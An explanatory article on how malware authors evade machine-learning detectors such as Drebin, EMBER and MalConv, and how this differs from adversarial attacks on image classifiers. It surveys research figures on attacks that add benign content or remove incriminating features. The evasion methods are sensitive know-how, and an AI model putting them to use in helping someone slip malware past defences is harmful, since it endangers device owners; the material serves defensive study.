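# Evading malware detectors: why malicious features must be removed, and how this differs from fooling image classifiers

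## What a malware detector measures and what evading it means

Malware is software that works against the person whose device it runs on, such as by stealing data, locking files for ransom or sending text messages at the owner's expense. A malware detector is a program that examines a file and classifies it as malicious or benign. Antivirus products long relied on signatures, hand-written rules that each match a small family of known malware. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, point out that such rules usually miss new malware, even when it behaves the same way as known malware. Since at least 2001, researchers have therefore also trained detectors on large collections of malicious and benign files, using a learning algorithm to find the properties that distinguish the two.

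People can fool learned detectors on purpose. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Malware authors also want to cause a misclassification, but their altered file can look like anything as long as it still runs and does its damage. They mostly add harmless-looking content, which seldom breaks a program. If additions don't lower the detector's malware score, they have to remove incriminating content.

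### From file to score

A learned detector first reduces a file to features, which are numbers that represent its properties. Imported functions are a typical example. A Windows program uses external libraries for many tasks, such as opening a file or contacting a server, and it normally contains a table of the library functions it imports. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) describes the simplest way to record that table, which is to create one feature for every library function in the training data and set it to 1 if the program imports the function and 0 if it does not.

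Android apps offer a similar list. To send text messages, an app must request a permission called SEND_SMS in a file called the manifest. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) presents a detector that uses such declarations and the app's code. The detector collects eight kinds of text strings, including permissions, hardware components, calls to sensitive system functions and network addresses. Across all the apps in the study, it found roughly 545,000 different features. Each app has only a small fraction of them, so its description is a very long row of zeros with a few ones.

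The next step turns the features into a score. Drebin does this by addition. Training assigns a weight *w* to every feature *s*, and the score of an app *x* is the sum of the weights of the features it contains:

f(x) = Σ w(s), over all features s present in x.

Drebin flags the app as malicious if the score exceeds a threshold *t*. Arp and colleagues illustrate the sum with FakeInstaller, a family of malware that hides in repackaged copies of popular apps and sends expensive text messages. On average over the family, the call sendSMS contributed 1.12 to the score, the permission SEND_SMS 0.84 and the telephony hardware component 0.57, for a total of about 2.5 from these three features alone.

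A weight can also be negative, in which case the feature lowers the score. Drebin's false positives suggest that negative weights are important. Most of the benign apps it wrongly flagged used text messaging and sensitive data, much as malware does, and they often showed very little benign behaviour to offset this.

Other detectors combine features in more complicated ways, but they still compute a score from the features and compare it with a threshold. EMBER, a common reference point for Windows files, is a public dataset and feature format published with a baseline detector. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) describes 1.1 million files by eight groups of features, including imported functions, headers, sections, statistics about text strings, and how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. The baseline detector feeds the resulting 2,351 numbers for each file to a hundred small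 decision trees, each a branching series of tests on the features, and adds up their outputs.

Only some of EMBER's features record whether something is present or absent. Adding an import changes one feature from 0 to 1 and usually leaves the features for other imports unchanged, although some function names share a slot because EMBER maps them all into 1,024 slots. Anderson and Roth convert the byte histogram into proportions, however, so adding bytes of one value lowers the recorded share of every other value. An attacker who only adds content to the file can therefore still reduce some of its features.

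MalConv, the neural network that Raff and colleagues introduced, reads a file's raw bytes in order, up to about two million of them, instead of using a prepared list of features. It replaces each byte with a short row of learned numbers and scans the file in 500-byte windows for 128 learned patterns. For each pattern it keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the file, and its last layers turn those responses into a score. A pattern's position therefore matters little, which suits Windows programs because their parts can appear in almost any order. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) recounts in its review of earlier work that later raw-byte detectors have moved from networks of this type to Transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

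All these descriptions omit a lot of information. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) examined a collection of Android apps using a vocabulary of 10,000 features, the same size as in several published detectors. For the median app, the vocabulary covered 28% of the strings that Drebin's method extracts. Two apps that differ only in strings outside the vocabulary receive identical descriptions and therefore identical scores.

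The labels in the training data are approximate too. Researchers rarely inspect the files by hand and usually rely on VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus products on each submitted file. Arp and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least two of ten chosen scanners flagged it. For their EMBER dataset, Anderson and Roth required more than 40 scanners to flag a file, and they concede that this makes the dataset relatively easy.

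### Static and dynamic analysis

Drebin, EMBER and MalConv all use static analysis, which examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program in a controlled environment, often a virtual machine, and records what it does, such as the files it opens, the functions it calls and the addresses it contacts. Both methods can produce the same kind of feature. For instance, Incer and colleagues used VirusTotal to get both the functions listed in a program's import table and the functions it loaded while running in a sandbox.

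Raff and colleagues list several drawbacks of detecting malware by running files and watching their behaviour. Running every file takes a lot of computing power. Some malware checks whether it is being observed and, if so, hides its malicious behaviour. The test machine may also lack something the malware needs to act. Static analysis takes less computing power and can stop a file before it runs. Drebin's static analysis took about ten seconds per app on the smartphones of its day.

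Static analysis can miss code that a program's author has disguised or that the program downloads only later. Arp and colleagues acknowledge this limit for Drebin, and no refinement will remove it entirely, because deciding from the file alone whether a program is malicious is undecidable in general. Static detectors nevertheless remain a key first line of defence in 2026, according to Herzog and colleagues, because they can classify large numbers of files using few resources.

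### Two error rates

A malware detector's detection rate is the share of malicious files it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign files it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a file raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate.

The EMBER baseline, which scores files from 0 to 1, shows the trade-off between detection and false positives. With the threshold at 0.871, Anderson and Roth measured a detection rate of about 93% at a false positive rate below 0.1%. When they allowed false positives of up to 1%, detection rose above 98%. MalConv, which they trained on the same files, did slightly worse, detecting 92.2% of malware at the lower false positive limit and 97.3% at the higher one.

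A malware detector with a false positive rate of 1% would raise a thousand false alarms on a computer with 100,000 benign files. Drebin detected 94% of malware at that rate, which Arp and colleagues considered acceptable because the average American smartphone in 2012 had only 41 apps. However, the ten commercial scanners in their comparison had false positive rates between 0% and 0.3%.

Vendors have good reason to be strict about false alarms. A product that blocks a new Windows system file could do more harm than much of the malware it stops. For that reason, AV-TEST's *Endurance Test*, which dates from an earlier era of Windows, always included the latest versions of such files. False alarms can also hurt a vendor's reputation. AV-Comparatives measures them alongside detection (*Details of False Alarms*, 2026), and it adjusted the award levels of products with many false alarms in its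 *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026*.

A detector can also perform well on average but miss certain kinds of malware. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to EMBER with 3.2 million files in six formats, and its baseline detected 94.48% of malicious files at a false positive rate of 1%. Joyce and colleagues also set aside 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal had flagged at first. On a scale that combines detection with the reliability of the alarms, where 1 is perfect, a detector trained on all six formats scored 0.997 on the ordinary test files and 0.57 when these evasive files replaced the ordinary malware. Part of the drop occurred because malware was much rarer in the second test, but Joyce and colleagues still conclude that their detectors struggle with such files, as the commercial products had.

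### Evasion and the attacker's knowledge

Evasion means changing a malicious file so that a trained detector classifies it as benign. In the notation of Incer and colleagues, the attacker starts with a file *x* that the detector flags, f(x) = 1, and looks for a variant *x′* with f(x′) = 0 that keeps the original's malicious function. Here *f* is the final verdict, after the comparison with the threshold. The attacker can change only the file, not the feature extraction method or the trained model.

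Poisoning is a different attack, in which someone corrupts the data from which the detector learns. For example, spammers could poison a spam filter trained on users' reports by signing up as users and reporting their own messages as legitimate. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists evasion and poisoning separately in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Research on evasion commonly assumes that the training data are uncorrupted.

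*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) observes that malware authors want their files to pass as benign, while developers of benign programs do not want theirs flagged. Evaders therefore seek only one direction of error, and a defender can concentrate on changes that lower the detector's score.

How easily an attacker can find such changes depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the detector and its parameters; Fleshman and colleagues assume the attacker also has the training data. A black-box attacker doesn't know the detector's internals and may only be able to submit files and see the verdicts. Real attackers seldom know everything, but the white-box assumption is useful to defenders. If a detector withstands every change of a certain kind from an attacker with full knowledge, it also withstands those changes from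 anyone who knows less.

### Origins in spam filtering

The theory of evasion began with spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) objected that standard learning methods treat the data as independent of the classifier, whereas spammers rewrite their messages in response to the filter. They modelled this as a game between a classifier and an adversary, in which each change to a message has a cost for the adversary and changes the classifier's score. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, and makes them only if the total cost is less than the gain from getting through. A spammer, for example, will not alter an advertisement so much that it no longer sells anything. In their experiments, a filter that anticipated these changes could greatly outperform an ordinary one.

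Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows all of the other's parameters, which they admitted was unlikely in practice. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped this assumption and let the adversary only submit examples and see the verdicts. This is enough to evade filters that add up weights. If features are either present or absent and every change counts equally, the adversary can find a message that the filter accepts with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a manageable number of queries. Keeping the weights secret is therefore a weak defence for this type of filter.

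In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, the same two authors measured how vulnerable such filters were. One of their two filters used naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. The weight of a word is

log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ].

A word ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail has a weight of about +2.3, and one ten times as common in legitimate mail has a weight of about −2.3. If a message contains both words, their weights cancel. A "good word" attack exploits this by adding words typical of legitimate email until the total weight falls below the threshold.

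Lowd and Meek trained their filters on 500,000 messages that volunteers at Hotmail had labelled. An attacker with no feedback from the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer, and one who could send test queries needed only 30. The words had to be well chosen. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them. These figures are for a false positive rate of 10%, far higher than any antivirus vendor would accept. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried 5%, the filters became more vulnerable, as one would expect, since a higher threshold for blocking leaves the attacker less evidence to cancel.

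Spammers also hid the words that gave them away, for instance by writing "vi@gra". The misspelling removes the telltale feature from the filter's description of the message, but a human reader still understands the word. A malware author cannot misspell the name of a Windows function in the same way, because Windows would then fail to connect the program to that function.

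## How the attacker's task differs between images and malware

Like the "vi@gra" trick, attacks on image classifiers depend on human perception, because the altered picture has to look right to a person while the classifier gets it wrong. Altered malware has to work on a computer instead, so researchers set different rules for what an attacker may change in each task.

### The norm ball

A digital image is a list of numbers that give the brightness of each colour at each pixel. Call the list *x*, its correct label *y* and the classifier *f*. The attacker adds a list of changes δ and succeeds if

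f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the overall size of the changes, and ε is the largest size allowed. All the images within that distance of the original form its norm ball. The attacker may change any pixel in any direction, as long as the resulting image stays inside the ball.

There are several norms to choose from. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance. *VoteAlign* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on the image classifier CLIP, uses the L∞ norm with a bound of 3/255. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so no value may change by more than 3. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) describes attacks under an L∞ bound as "the field-standard threat model".

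Changes this small can fool a classifier because their effects add up across many pixel values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains this with a linear approximation. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, an attacker who moves each value by ε in the helpful direction shifts the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Suppose an image has 150,000 values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. With ε at 3/255, the score can move by about 17.6, although each value contributes only about 0.00012.

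The bound is only a rough proxy for the condition that a person still sees the same thing. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a human but usually a large one in any of these norms. Conversely, a change that replaces the object in a picture can measure smaller than one that is barely visible. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) compares two alterations of a photograph of a tennis ball. One is nearly imperceptible and has an L2 size of 24.3, while the other replaces the ball with a strawberry and has an L2 size of 23.2.

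*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that this causes a problem for defenders. A classifier trained to ignore changes within a small radius may still misclassify images with somewhat larger changes that leave the object the same. A larger radius also includes changes that replace the object, such as one that turns a goldfinch into a pineapple, so the classifier wrongly keeps the old label.

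### Behaviour in place of appearance

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) illustrates the image case with a spam message that poses as a letter from a bank. The spammer alters the bank's logo so that the filter fails to recognise it but the recipient still takes it for genuine. The alteration has to be small, because the recipient would notice a large one. The victim of malware doesn't look at the bytes of the file, so the attacker can change them heavily as long as the program still does what it was written to do, such as stealing passwords or encrypting disks. The attacker can therefore use any program that behaves like the original, however different its contents.

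Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, write this as a formal condition. The altered file x′ = x + δ must satisfy

δ ∈ S(x) and Sem(x) = Sem(x′),

where S(x) is the set of changes available for that particular file and Sem stands for what a program does. No ε appears in the condition, so the size of the change doesn't matter.

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit to a classifier. Under the strictest rule, the attacker receives an example and must return one that a human can't tell apart from it. Under the loosest, the attacker may submit anything. They call the malware case "payload-constrained", meaning that the attacker may submit any file that delivers its malicious payload. At least two papers on defending malware detectors had nevertheless borrowed the rule that changes must be small, and limited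 how many features the attacker could alter. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would accept such a limit, or that they would start from a randomly chosen malicious file, since they can switch to a different program if the first is hard to disguise.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether the program will still work as before. According to Fleshman and colleagues, changing an arbitrary byte will most likely alter what the program does or stop it from running. Yet an attacker can add a great deal of content that the program never uses without affecting its behaviour.

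### Labels, values and directions

Attacks on image classifiers and malware detectors also differ in what makes a label correct. A picture shows a cat if people see a cat in it, and image researchers assume that people will still see one after any change inside the norm ball, a fixed limit on the size of the change. A computer can check that limit almost instantly, but the assumption can be wrong. A program is malicious because of what it does when it runs, so checking its label correctly means running it and interpreting its behavior.

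Pixels and bytes are both whole numbers from 0 to 255, but only pixel values have a meaningful order. A brightness of 117 is almost the same as 116. In the machine code of Intel-compatible processors, byte 116 can mean "jump if equal" and byte 117 "jump if not equal", so changing the byte by one can reverse a program's decision. Attacks on image classifiers typically use the gradient, which shows how the classifier's score responds to a slight change in each input value. Bytes allow no slight changes, so this calculation doesn't apply to them directly. The file must also follow the rules of its format, or the operating system won't load it.

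Image attackers can often choose among many errors. In an untargeted attack, such as the one *VoteAlign* studies, any wrong label counts as a success, so a cat may be classified as a dog or a teapot. A targeted attack succeeds only if it produces one particular wrong label. A malware author always needs the label "benign", whereas an image classifier with a thousand classes has to withstand attempts to make it mistake any class for any other.

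Finally, a pixel can become darker as easily as it becomes brighter. Fleshman and colleagues conclude that "adding" and "removing" features have no real meaning for images, and in their own image experiments they limit the attacker by L1 distance instead. Many malware features record whether something is present or absent, and the two directions of change differ greatly in difficulty. The contrast shows up in the limits on a single change δᵢ. For an image under the L∞ norm they are symmetric:

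−ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε.

For an attacker who can only add present-or-absent features, they are

0 ≤ δᵢ ≤ 1 − xᵢ.

If the feature is absent (xᵢ = 0), the attacker may add it. If it is present (xᵢ = 1), both limits are zero, so the feature stays. This rule overstates how hard some features are to remove, but it describes the additive attacks that most research has studied.

### Problem space and feature space

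A detector scores the numerical description it computes from a program, not the program itself, and an attacker can think about either the program or its description. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of how the two relate. The problem space is the set of actual objects, such as programs or images. The feature space is the set of numerical descriptions, and a function φ, the feature mapping, takes each object *z* to its description x = φ(z).

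For images, the distinction between the object and its description hardly matters. The description is the pixel values, so an attacker who finds values that fool the classifier can save them as a picture. Some classifiers compute further features internally, and these may not determine the picture uniquely, but the attacker can usually trace the gradient back through the calculation to the pixels.

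Feature mappings for software typically allow neither. Different programs can share one description, as with Android apps that differ only in strings outside the detector's vocabulary. Some descriptions also match no program. For instance, an attacker who edits only the numbers in EMBER's byte histogram might raise one proportion and leave the others alone. The proportions would then add up to more than 1, which is impossible for a real file.

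Other descriptions match real files that are useless to the attacker. Deleting the sendSMS call from FakeInstaller's list of features lowers its Drebin score, and many apps lack that call. An attacker would still need an app that sends the expensive text messages in some other way.

Pierazzi and colleagues use the term "inverse feature-mapping problem" for the task of getting from a description back to an object. Researchers have often left it unsolved. Of more than 1,600 papers on attacks against machine learning from the preceding six years, roughly 40 dealt with malware, and many of those worked entirely in the feature space. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) compared several attacks on Windows detectors but could not test whether one of them preserved the malware's behaviour, because that attack produced only altered features and no files to run.

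### Four constraints on a real attack

According to Pierazzi and colleagues, an altered object must meet four kinds of constraint to count as a real attack. These constraints apply to both images and programs but are much harder to satisfy for programs.

**Available transformations** are the changes the attacker can make. In an image, a pixel can take any whole value from 0 to 255. With a program, the attacker may, for example, be able to add content but not remove any.

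**Preserved semantics** means that the altered object still does or means what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues count two programs as equivalent if they pass every test in a chosen set. The value of the result then depends on the tests. *DroidBreaker* (2026) finds that earlier attacks on Android detectors used minimal and inconsistent checks on their altered apps. Some researchers confirmed only that the app could be repackaged, and most also confirmed that it installed, but neither check involves running the app. Those who did run it typically checked that it started without crashing, which an app can do even after losing its malicious function.

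Stricter tests run the original and altered programs in a sandbox and compare records of what they do. By this standard, *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* found that fewer than half of the variants from one earlier attack kept their original behaviour, compared with over 91% for the attack it introduced. *Tarallo* (2025) ran each original and altered program five times and found that behaviour was preserved in 89% of cases. In *PhantomCall* (2026), 147 of the 1,706 variants that had evaded a detector (8.6%) failed the test.

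Some of these failures may be false alarms, because malware doesn't always behave the same way twice. *PhantomCall* allows for this by running every original twice and using the difference between the two runs as a baseline. Even so, an evasion rate that counts every misclassified file probably overstates how many working malicious programs evaded detection.

**Plausibility** means that the object looks realistic to a person who inspects it. The victim of malware never examines the file, but a security analyst may do so later, and code that looks artificial would arouse suspicion. Plausibility is hard to check automatically, so researchers have often asked human judges. For an image attack, it overlaps heavily with preserved semantics, since both depend on what people see.

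**Robustness to preprocessing** means that the attacker's change survives any processing before classification. Compressing an image can wipe out small changes to its pixels. Similarly, a defender can strip out code that a program never executes, or ignore permissions that an app requests but never uses. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier attack on Android detectors because it only added entries to the manifest. This keeps the app working, but a check for unused permissions could discard the entries. Defenders can also use this constraint to look for features that are weak because an attacker can fake them with unused content.

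### Side-effect features

Meeting these constraints can alter the description in ways that the attacker didn't intend. If an attacker wants a program to contain a certain function call, the call needs valid inputs and may depend on other components, which the detector may record as well. Pierazzi and colleagues call such by-products side-effect features and write the description of the altered program as

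φ(z′) = x + δ + η,

where *x* is the original description, δ is the intended change and η contains the side effects.

Side effects can help or hurt the attacker. In a detector that adds up weights, as Drebin does, a harmless-looking feature might have a weight of −0.8. If the code that carries this feature also brings in two others with weights of +0.3 and +0.1, the score falls by only 0.4. The attacker generally can't calculate the side effects, η, in advance, and the same addition may have different side effects in two different programs. Images largely avoid this problem because changing one pixel doesn't change the others.

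From this framework Pierazzi and colleagues derive two conditions for a successful attack. The first, which is necessary, is that some description satisfying the feature-space constraints fools the classifier. The second is that the attacker knows how to produce every permitted change to the description exactly, in a real object that meets all four constraints. Together, the two conditions are sufficient. They give images as a case where the second condition holds, since an attacker can set each pixel independently. With programs, the attacker may know of a description that would evade the detector and still have to search for a file that comes close enough to it.

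The necessary condition spares defenders from examining every possible file if they can show that no permitted change to the description gets past the detector. The proof fails, however, if the list of permitted changes omits one that an attacker can make. For example, a defender might assume that adding content never lowers a feature, but it can lower EMBER's byte proportions.

### Files with no evading variant

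For some combinations of file and detector, there may be nothing for the attacker to find. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, states this formally. Let V(m) be the set of all variants of a malicious file *m* that preserve its function, and let D(m′) = 0 mean that the detector *D* calls the variant m′ benign. The set of successful evasions is then

E(m, D) = { m′ ∈ V(m) : D(m′) = 0 }.

Every variant has to keep the malicious function, so the detector might flag all of them. E(m, D) would then be empty, and no attack could succeed, however long it searched. Rullo adds that even when the set has members, no fixed number of attempts guarantees that an attack will find one.

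This argument shows that the set of evasions can be empty, but it doesn't identify any file for which it is. A detector that flags every file leaves no evasions for any malware, but it is useless. A defender needs a detector that leaves few or no evasions and still lets benign programs through.

Rullo's experiments show how much the outcome depends on the attack. He tried 11 published attack techniques against MalConv, using five files from each of 57 malware families, 285 in all. The most successful technique failed to produce an evading variant for 3.5% of the files, and the least successful failed for 99%. All 11 failed on 1.7%, or about five files. Those five may still have evading variants, because Rullo limited the number of attempts. Some of the successes may be worthless, since he didn't check whether the altered programs still worked. He wanted training data for a detector, which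 doesn't require working malware.

### Image attackers who ignore the norm ball

Many real image attackers don't keep their changes small, although the comparison so far has assumed they do. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need changes that no human could notice, and found no convincing example. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match have to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. They crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers tolerate this because they want to see the fight. Spammers design their image advertisements from scratch, so there is no original to resemble. A vandal could endanger self-driving cars by knocking over a stop sign, without making the subtle alterations that researchers have often cited as a danger.

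Phishing offers evidence on a larger scale. Phishing sites imitate the login pages of well-known companies to steal passwords, and some detectors look for a company's logo on a site that doesn't belong to it. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven detectors based on visual appearance, most of them on about 451,000 real phishing pages. Many of the pages that evaded detection differed visibly from the originals. One had "FACEBOOK" in capitals and a different typeface where the real site has "facebook". Others had no logo, which left logo-based detectors with nothing to match. Those phishers had removed an incriminating feature that their pages didn't need to collect passwords.

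*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) studied phishing pages from a security company whose detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues also searched a public database of AI incidents and found no real case that stemmed from adversarial examples of the kind researchers compute.

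Appearance can matter for malware too. FakeInstaller's copies of popular apps have to look convincing on the screen, even though the user never sees their code. The norm ball is therefore a convention of image research, and the underlying difference is what the attacker's changes must preserve. The pirate's video must still show the boxing match and the phishing page must still deceive its visitor, but people can recognise a boxing match through heavy distortion. A processor carries out whatever instructions it finds, so one wrong byte may break the program.

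Fleshman and colleagues suggest an image attack that would work like the usual attack on malware. The attacker would add pixels outside the area that the viewer's software displays. A person would see only the original image, but the classifier would also read the added pixels, which could show whatever class the attacker wanted. Executable files have room for such additions because their format permits sections that the program never uses. A defender could crop the image before classifying it, but cropping a program is harder because a detector can't always identify the unused sections, even when their contents look random.

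## Adding harmless content and removing incriminating content

An attacker can lower a malicious file's score by adding harmless-looking content that outweighs the incriminating features still in the file, or by making some of those features disappear from the detector's description of the file. Adding content is usually enough against an ordinary detector.

### A toy example

Suppose a detector adds 2 to a file's malice score for feature A and 1.5 for feature B, and subtracts 1 for each harmless feature. It flags any file that scores 2 or more. A malicious file with A, B and no harmless features scores 3.5.

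| Change to the file | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | Malicious |
| Add one harmless feature | 2.5 | Malicious |
| Add two harmless features | 1.5 | Benign |
| Lose B | 2.0 | Malicious |
| Lose A | 1.5 | Benign |
| Lose B and add one harmless feature | 1.0 | Benign |

Adding two harmless features and removing A both produce a score of 1.5, but the additions leave both A and B in the file. Anyone who read the list of its features would still find all the original evidence. The detector still counts that evidence too, but the harmless features lower the final score.

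The last row combines both kinds of change. Pierazzi and colleagues classify every change to a file as an addition, a removal or a modification, which they define as a combination of addition and removal.

Some changes are hard to classify as additions or removals because they affect the file and the features that describe it in opposite ways. For instance, adding bytes to a file can lower a proportion in EMBER's byte histogram.

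### When the attacker has to remove features

The attacker's goal is to get a benign verdict, and removing malicious features is one way to do that. With the toy detector, the attacker can either add harmless features or remove A. If each added feature carries a penalty of *c* and removing A carries a penalty of *r*, removing A is the better choice only when *r* is less than 2*c*.

The choice depends on how much weight the detector gives to harmless features. If each one subtracts *w* from the score, the number of additions *n* must satisfy

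n > (3.5 − 2) / w.

When *w* is 1, two additions are enough. When *w* is 0.1, the attacker needs 16, so removing A is the better option if it takes less effort than that. When *w* is 0, no number of additions works, and the attacker has to remove A, however hard that is, or give up on this file. Attackers are therefore forced to remove content only when the detector ignores additions, as some detectors do by design.

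In an experiment on Android malware, attacks shifted from adding features to removing them as the detector put less weight on harmless ones. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, simulated an attacker with full knowledge of Drebin, the detector that adds up a weight for each feature. The attacker could add any feature but could remove only those in the app's code, not those in the manifest. Changing two features cut the detection rate to 60%, at a false positive rate of 1%.

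Demontis and colleagues then trained a hardened version that limits the size of every weight, so that no single feature matters much. The attacker had to change fifteen features to bring detection down to the same 60%. In this version, harmless features also ended up with smaller weights than malicious ones. The attack's five most frequent changes were all additions against the original Drebin, but all removals against the hardened version.

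"Harmless" here describes any feature that lowers the detector's score. To evade the original Drebin, the attack most often added a call that reads the text of an SMS message. A person might find that call suspicious in an unknown app, but training had given it a negative weight.

### How well additions work against unrestricted detectors

In 2018, Fleshman and colleagues measured how often malware could evade detection when the attacker only added content. They trained two detectors on two million Windows files, including MalConv, the neural network that reads raw bytes, and gave the attacker full knowledge of both. They then appended a section that the program never uses to each of 1,000 randomly chosen malicious files, and filled it with bytes chosen to lower the detector's score. MalConv classified 95.4% of the modified files as benign. The evasion rate rose with the size of the added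 section until the section reached about a quarter of the file's size, then levelled off.

MalConv still flagged the other 4.6%, partly because of rounding. Their scores were so close to the maximum that the computer rounded them to exactly 1, which left the attack without a gradient to follow. Fleshman and colleagues expect that a persistent attacker could get past this obstacle too.

The second detector looks for particular sequences of six bytes and adds up their weights. Training gave a non-zero weight to about 67,000 of the million most frequent sequences. Fleshman and colleagues added the most benign of these to each malicious file, one at a time. Once they had added 41, every file evaded the detector.

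Both detectors performed reasonably well without an attack. MalConv classified 94.1% of the test files correctly, and the byte-sequence detector 95.5%. However, about 9% of the files that MalConv flagged were benign, as were about 7% of those flagged by the byte-sequence detector, which is too many false alarms for a commercial product. A vendor would therefore raise the threshold for flagging a file, which would make evasion even easier.

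Fleshman and colleagues also repeated the "good word" attack on two spam filters they had trained on public email collections from 2006 and 2007. Adding seven words got every spam message past the 2006 filter, and adding four was enough for the 2007 filter. The 2007 filter was easier to evade even though it was more accurate on unaltered messages, at 99.7% against 96.5%. Lowd and Meek's attackers had needed far more words, but they had to guess the good words or find them by sending test messages, while the attacker in this experiment could read them from the filter's weights.

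Attackers rarely have full knowledge of the detector, so these figures describe a worst case. Herzog and colleagues compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge, using apps that appeared on Google Play between 2021 and 2024. They trained each detector on the apps from 2021 and updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps. In each of 30 test months, they attacked the malware that each detector had detected.

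Each of the five attacks inserts up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps into each malicious app. The attacks differ in what the attacker knows and how the attacker chooses the pieces. The success rate is the share of detected malware that the detector reclassifies as benign after the additions. The table averages this rate over the 13 detectors in the comparison that are not monotone, meaning that an added feature can lower their score.

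| Attack | What the attacker knows | How the attacker chooses additions | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind Random | The verdict | At random | 62.3% |
| Informed Random | The verdict and the features | At random, from pieces that add a feature the detector uses | 82.8% |
| AdvDroidZero | The verdict, features and score | By a search guided by the score | 61.3% |
| EvadeDroid | The verdict, features and score | At random, keeping only pieces that lower the score | 89.5% |
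| APG | Everything, including the model's parameters | The piece that lowers the score most at each step | 96.4% |

Blind Random's result is perhaps the most worrying for defenders, because this attacker succeeds more often than not without knowing which features the detector uses or seeing its score. More knowledge helped in most cases, although AdvDroidZero did worse than Informed Random. Blind Random also had an advantage because the other four had to respect limits meant to keep the altered apps realistic.

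Evasion rates for individual detectors varied widely around these averages. Blind Random evaded HCC, a neural network from 2023, 97.6% of the time, but evaded RAMDA, from 2021, only 12.2% of the time. Besides classifying each app, RAMDA tries to reconstruct the app's description with another neural network and flags the app if the reconstruction is poor. This may make it harder to hide malware by adding unrelated code, though Herzog and colleagues don't test that explanation. APG still evaded RAMDA 64.4% of the time.

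Herzog and colleagues calculated these success rates by using earlier records of which features each piece of code adds and computing the detector's response to the combined list of features. They describe the limit of 100 pieces as a high-dose stress test. The figures show how easily additions can change a detector's verdict, but some of the altered apps might not work if someone built them.

Attackers have also evaded deployed detectors by adding content. Herzog and colleagues cite an attack that evaded the phishing detector then used in Google's Chrome browser by inserting features associated with benign pages. They also cite an attack on PDFrate, which detects malicious PDF files. Added content reduced the detector's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

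### Cancellation and accumulation

In the toy detector, it's obvious why additions work, because everything goes into a single sum. Neural networks are more complicated, but Herzog and colleagues show that many of them also begin with a sum. Their main example is DeepDrebin, a network that uses the same kind of features as Drebin. Training gives each feature *s* a row of 200 numbers, w(s), in place of Drebin's single weight. The first layer adds up the rows of all the features present in the app:

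r = Σ w(s), over all features s present in the app.

The result is 200 totals, which Herzog and colleagues call channels. The network adds a constant to each total and replaces any negative result with zero, so a channel can be switched on or off. The later layers receive only these channels, not the features. Raising some channels (malware channels) tends to raise the malice score, and raising others (benign channels) tends to lower it.

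**Cancellation** occurs when added features reduce a malware channel. Suppose an app's incriminating features contribute 3 to the channel and each added feature contributes −1. Ignoring the constant, three additions bring the total to zero and switch the channel off. The incriminating features are still in the app and in the list that the detector extracted from it, but later layers no longer receive their signal through this channel, just as if the features had been removed.

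**Accumulation** occurs when added features increase the value of a benign channel. Each feature may contribute only 0.2, but 40 of them contribute 8, which can outweigh a strong malware signal. This can defeat a detector even if every malware channel keeps its full value. The later layers receive only the total, so a value of 8 has the same effect whether it came from one highly informative feature or 40 weak ones.

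Herzog and colleagues looked for cancellation and accumulation by counting how often channels were on before and after the APG attack. In DeepDrebin, the malware channels were on in an average of 28% of apps before the attack and 13% afterwards. For the benign channels, the average rose from 18% to 29%. The two effects had apparently worked together, and all 109 apps in this test evaded the detector.

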